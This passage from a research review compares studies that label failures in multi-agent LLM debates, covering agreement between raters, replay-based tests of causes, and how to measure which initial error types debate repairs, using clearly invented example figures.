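*Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate* examined 786 coding debates in which the debate judge accepted none of the answers. Failure therefore depended on the judge's decision, not on whether the code worked. Each debate received one label for how the agents' agreement changed. The most common label, given to 59% of the debates, was "ending divergence", in which agents start out agreeing and end up disagreeing.

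GPT-4o matched the human labels on 87.3% of 260 debates. But people had labelled 76.5% of these debates as ending divergence, so always choosing that label would have been only about 11 points less accurate. The sample was supposed to be random, yet its share of ending divergence is 17 points higher than the share in all 786 debates. Either the sample was unrepresentative or GPT-4o used the labels differently from people.

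The study also examined each failure by hand to look for its cause. It attributed failures in 115 debates, or 15%, to false assumptions that the agents either shared or held separately, and in another 172 to the debate judge's earlier choices, which steered the agents. This usefully separates individual mistakes from problems in the procedure, but the study gives no figure for agreement on the causes.

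*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of systems, including teams of agents that write software together. Its taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor specification, poor coordination and inadequate checking. When three people first labelled five records, their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24. After they refined the definitions together, it rose to 0.88. They labelled only 15 records in total, though, and people who weren't part of those discussions might agree less. Labels from OpenAI's o1 model agreed with the experts' labels at a kappa of 0.77.

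In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) looked at a smaller part of each debate. They define "problem drift" as a group's answer scoring lower than it did in an earlier round. Eight experts read 170 excerpts, each with three messages from the turn before the score fell and three from the turn in which it fell. The experts could choose more than one error type per excerpt. They marked lack of progress in 35% of excerpts, low-quality feedback in 26%, lack of clarity in 25% and a knowledge gap in 16%.

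Those error types don't correspond neatly to those for individual answers. "Lack of clarity" includes overgeneralisation, but also overanalysis and insignificant changes. The experts read only excerpts in which the score fell, so the figures don't show whether any of these errors makes a fall more likely.

| Study | What received a label | Who labelled it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* | 3,211 failed debates | Language models, with people checking 200 | Micro-F1 of 0.91 and 0.84 |
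| Li and colleagues | 100 failed debates | People | Not reported |
| *Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate* | 786 debates with no accepted answer | Two people for 260, GPT-4o for the rest | 87.3% between GPT-4o and people |
| Cemri and colleagues | More than 200 records of multi-agent systems | People and o1 | Kappa of 0.88 between people, 0.77 between o1 and people |
| Becker and colleagues | 170 excerpts from debates | Eight people, each with different excerpts | Unknown, because no two people read the same excerpt |

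The agreement figures use different measures and come from different tasks, so they don't show which taxonomy is most reliable. None of them measures how well raters label individual answers. Labels for whole debates also don't identify the individual mistakes, since "collective delusion" could describe three agents that lack the same fact or three that wrongly apply the same rule to an exception.

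### Changing a debate to test a cause

The best evidence about causes comes from changing a debate and running it again. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two question sets that require linking several facts. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and neither did adding a supervisor or assigning roles. This suggests that missing information caused many of the failures, even though "recovery" was the most common label.

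The tool *Introspecter* lets researchers test causes within a single debate by changing an agent's state partway through and rerunning the rest of the discussion. The paper's abstract describes the method but reports no results.

In the egg-laying example, B and C adopt A's answer, "only the platypus". To test whether A's mistake caused the group's, evaluators could change A's first message to "the platypus and the echidnas" and rerun the later rounds 20 times. If the group is then right 15 times, that isn't enough to show that A's mistake was the cause, because a rerun can turn out differently by chance even with A's original message.

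*ReplayRCA* (2026), which studies single agents that use tools, controls for this with a placebo. It repeats the agent's original action at the same point, then lets the agent continue with newly generated responses. For the debate, the placebo would be 20 reruns with A's original message. If the group were right in 4 of them, correcting A would have raised the success rate from 20% to 75%.

Correcting C's first message might help just as much. *DoVer*, a method for debugging multi-agent systems, found that several changes could each repair the same failure. There may therefore be no single agent that caused the failure. Replays can still show which changes would have helped, and that is usually what evaluators want to know.

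Replacing A's message tests the effect of A's mistake. Testing the effect of the exchange itself still requires the control in which agents reconsider alone.

### Which errors does debate repair?

To find out which errors debate repairs, evaluators can combine each agent's initial error label with its later answer. In the egg-laying example, the combined record would look like this:

| Agent | Initial error | Answer after debate | Change |
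|---|---|---|---|
| A | Knowledge gap (provisional) | Only the platypus | Still wrong, same error |
| B | Overgeneralisation | Only the platypus | Still wrong, different error |
| C | Misreading | Only the platypus | Still wrong, different error |

Unlike a before-and-after table of verdicts, this record shows that B and C dropped their original errors and took on A's answer.

With many questions, evaluators can calculate a repair rate for each initial error type. The following invented figures cover 400 initially wrong answers, and the last column comes from a control in which the same agents reconsider their answers alone.

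| Initial error | Number | Correct after debate | Wrong, same error | Wrong, different error | Correct after reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | 200 | 15% | 75% | 10% | 10% |
| Misreading | 80 | 60% | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Overgeneralisation | 120 | 40% | 45% | 15% | 35% |

The overall repair rate is about 32%, but the error types differ widely. Debate adds 40 percentage points for misreadings and only five for overgeneralisations, because agents fix almost as many overgeneralisations by themselves. Without the control, debate would seem good at fixing them.

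Evaluators should also divide the wrong answers by whether another agent was initially right. Suppose another agent was right in 50 of the 200 knowledge gaps, and debate repaired 25 of those 50 but only 5 of the other 150. Suppose also that another agent was right in 60 of the 80 misreadings, and debate repaired 45 of those 60 and 3 of the other 20. When another agent had the correct answer, debate repaired 50% of knowledge gaps and 75% of misreadings, which are much closer than the overall rates of 15% and 60%. Knowledge gaps would then look hard to repair mainly because the agents tended to lack the same facts.

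Initially correct answers need a separate table because they have no initial error to classify. If an agent changes its answer from "the platypus and the echidnas" to "only the platypus", it would be misleading to label the new answer a knowledge gap, because the agent had just stated the missing fact. The record should show whether the agent copied another agent's answer and, if so, what error that agent had made. Evaluators could then see which types of error spread most often.

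Unreliable labels make the repair rates of different error types look more alike. If debate repaired 60% of misreadings and 15% of knowledge gaps, but 30% of the answers labelled as misreadings were really knowledge gaps, the observed repair rate for misreadings would be about 47%. Small groups add random error even when the labels are perfect. A rate of 60% based on 80 answers to separate questions has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

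None of these studies reports repair rates by initial error type. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* comes closest, measuring how often an error that appears before the last round is still present at the end. Misread questions and unsupported assumptions were among the easier errors to correct, while wrong interpretations that survived a correction and premature consensus were among the hardest. But every debate it analyzed ended with a wrong answer, so an error could disappear without the group reaching the right one. The wrong interpretations were also labeled as such only if they had survived a correction, which makes their persistence less surprising.

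Becker and colleagues report how often groups recovered after their score fell, by task, not by error type. Groups recovered in 45% of these cases on ethics questions, 19% on questions that require several reasoning steps, and 9% in translation. The differences could come from the errors that each task produces or from how hard the answers are to check.

Existing records may fill the gap. The communication-failure study saved every agent's answer and reasoning in each round, and the reference answer. Researchers could label the initial errors in those records and calculate how often each type was later repaired. They would need new runs to see how many errors the agents would have fixed alone.
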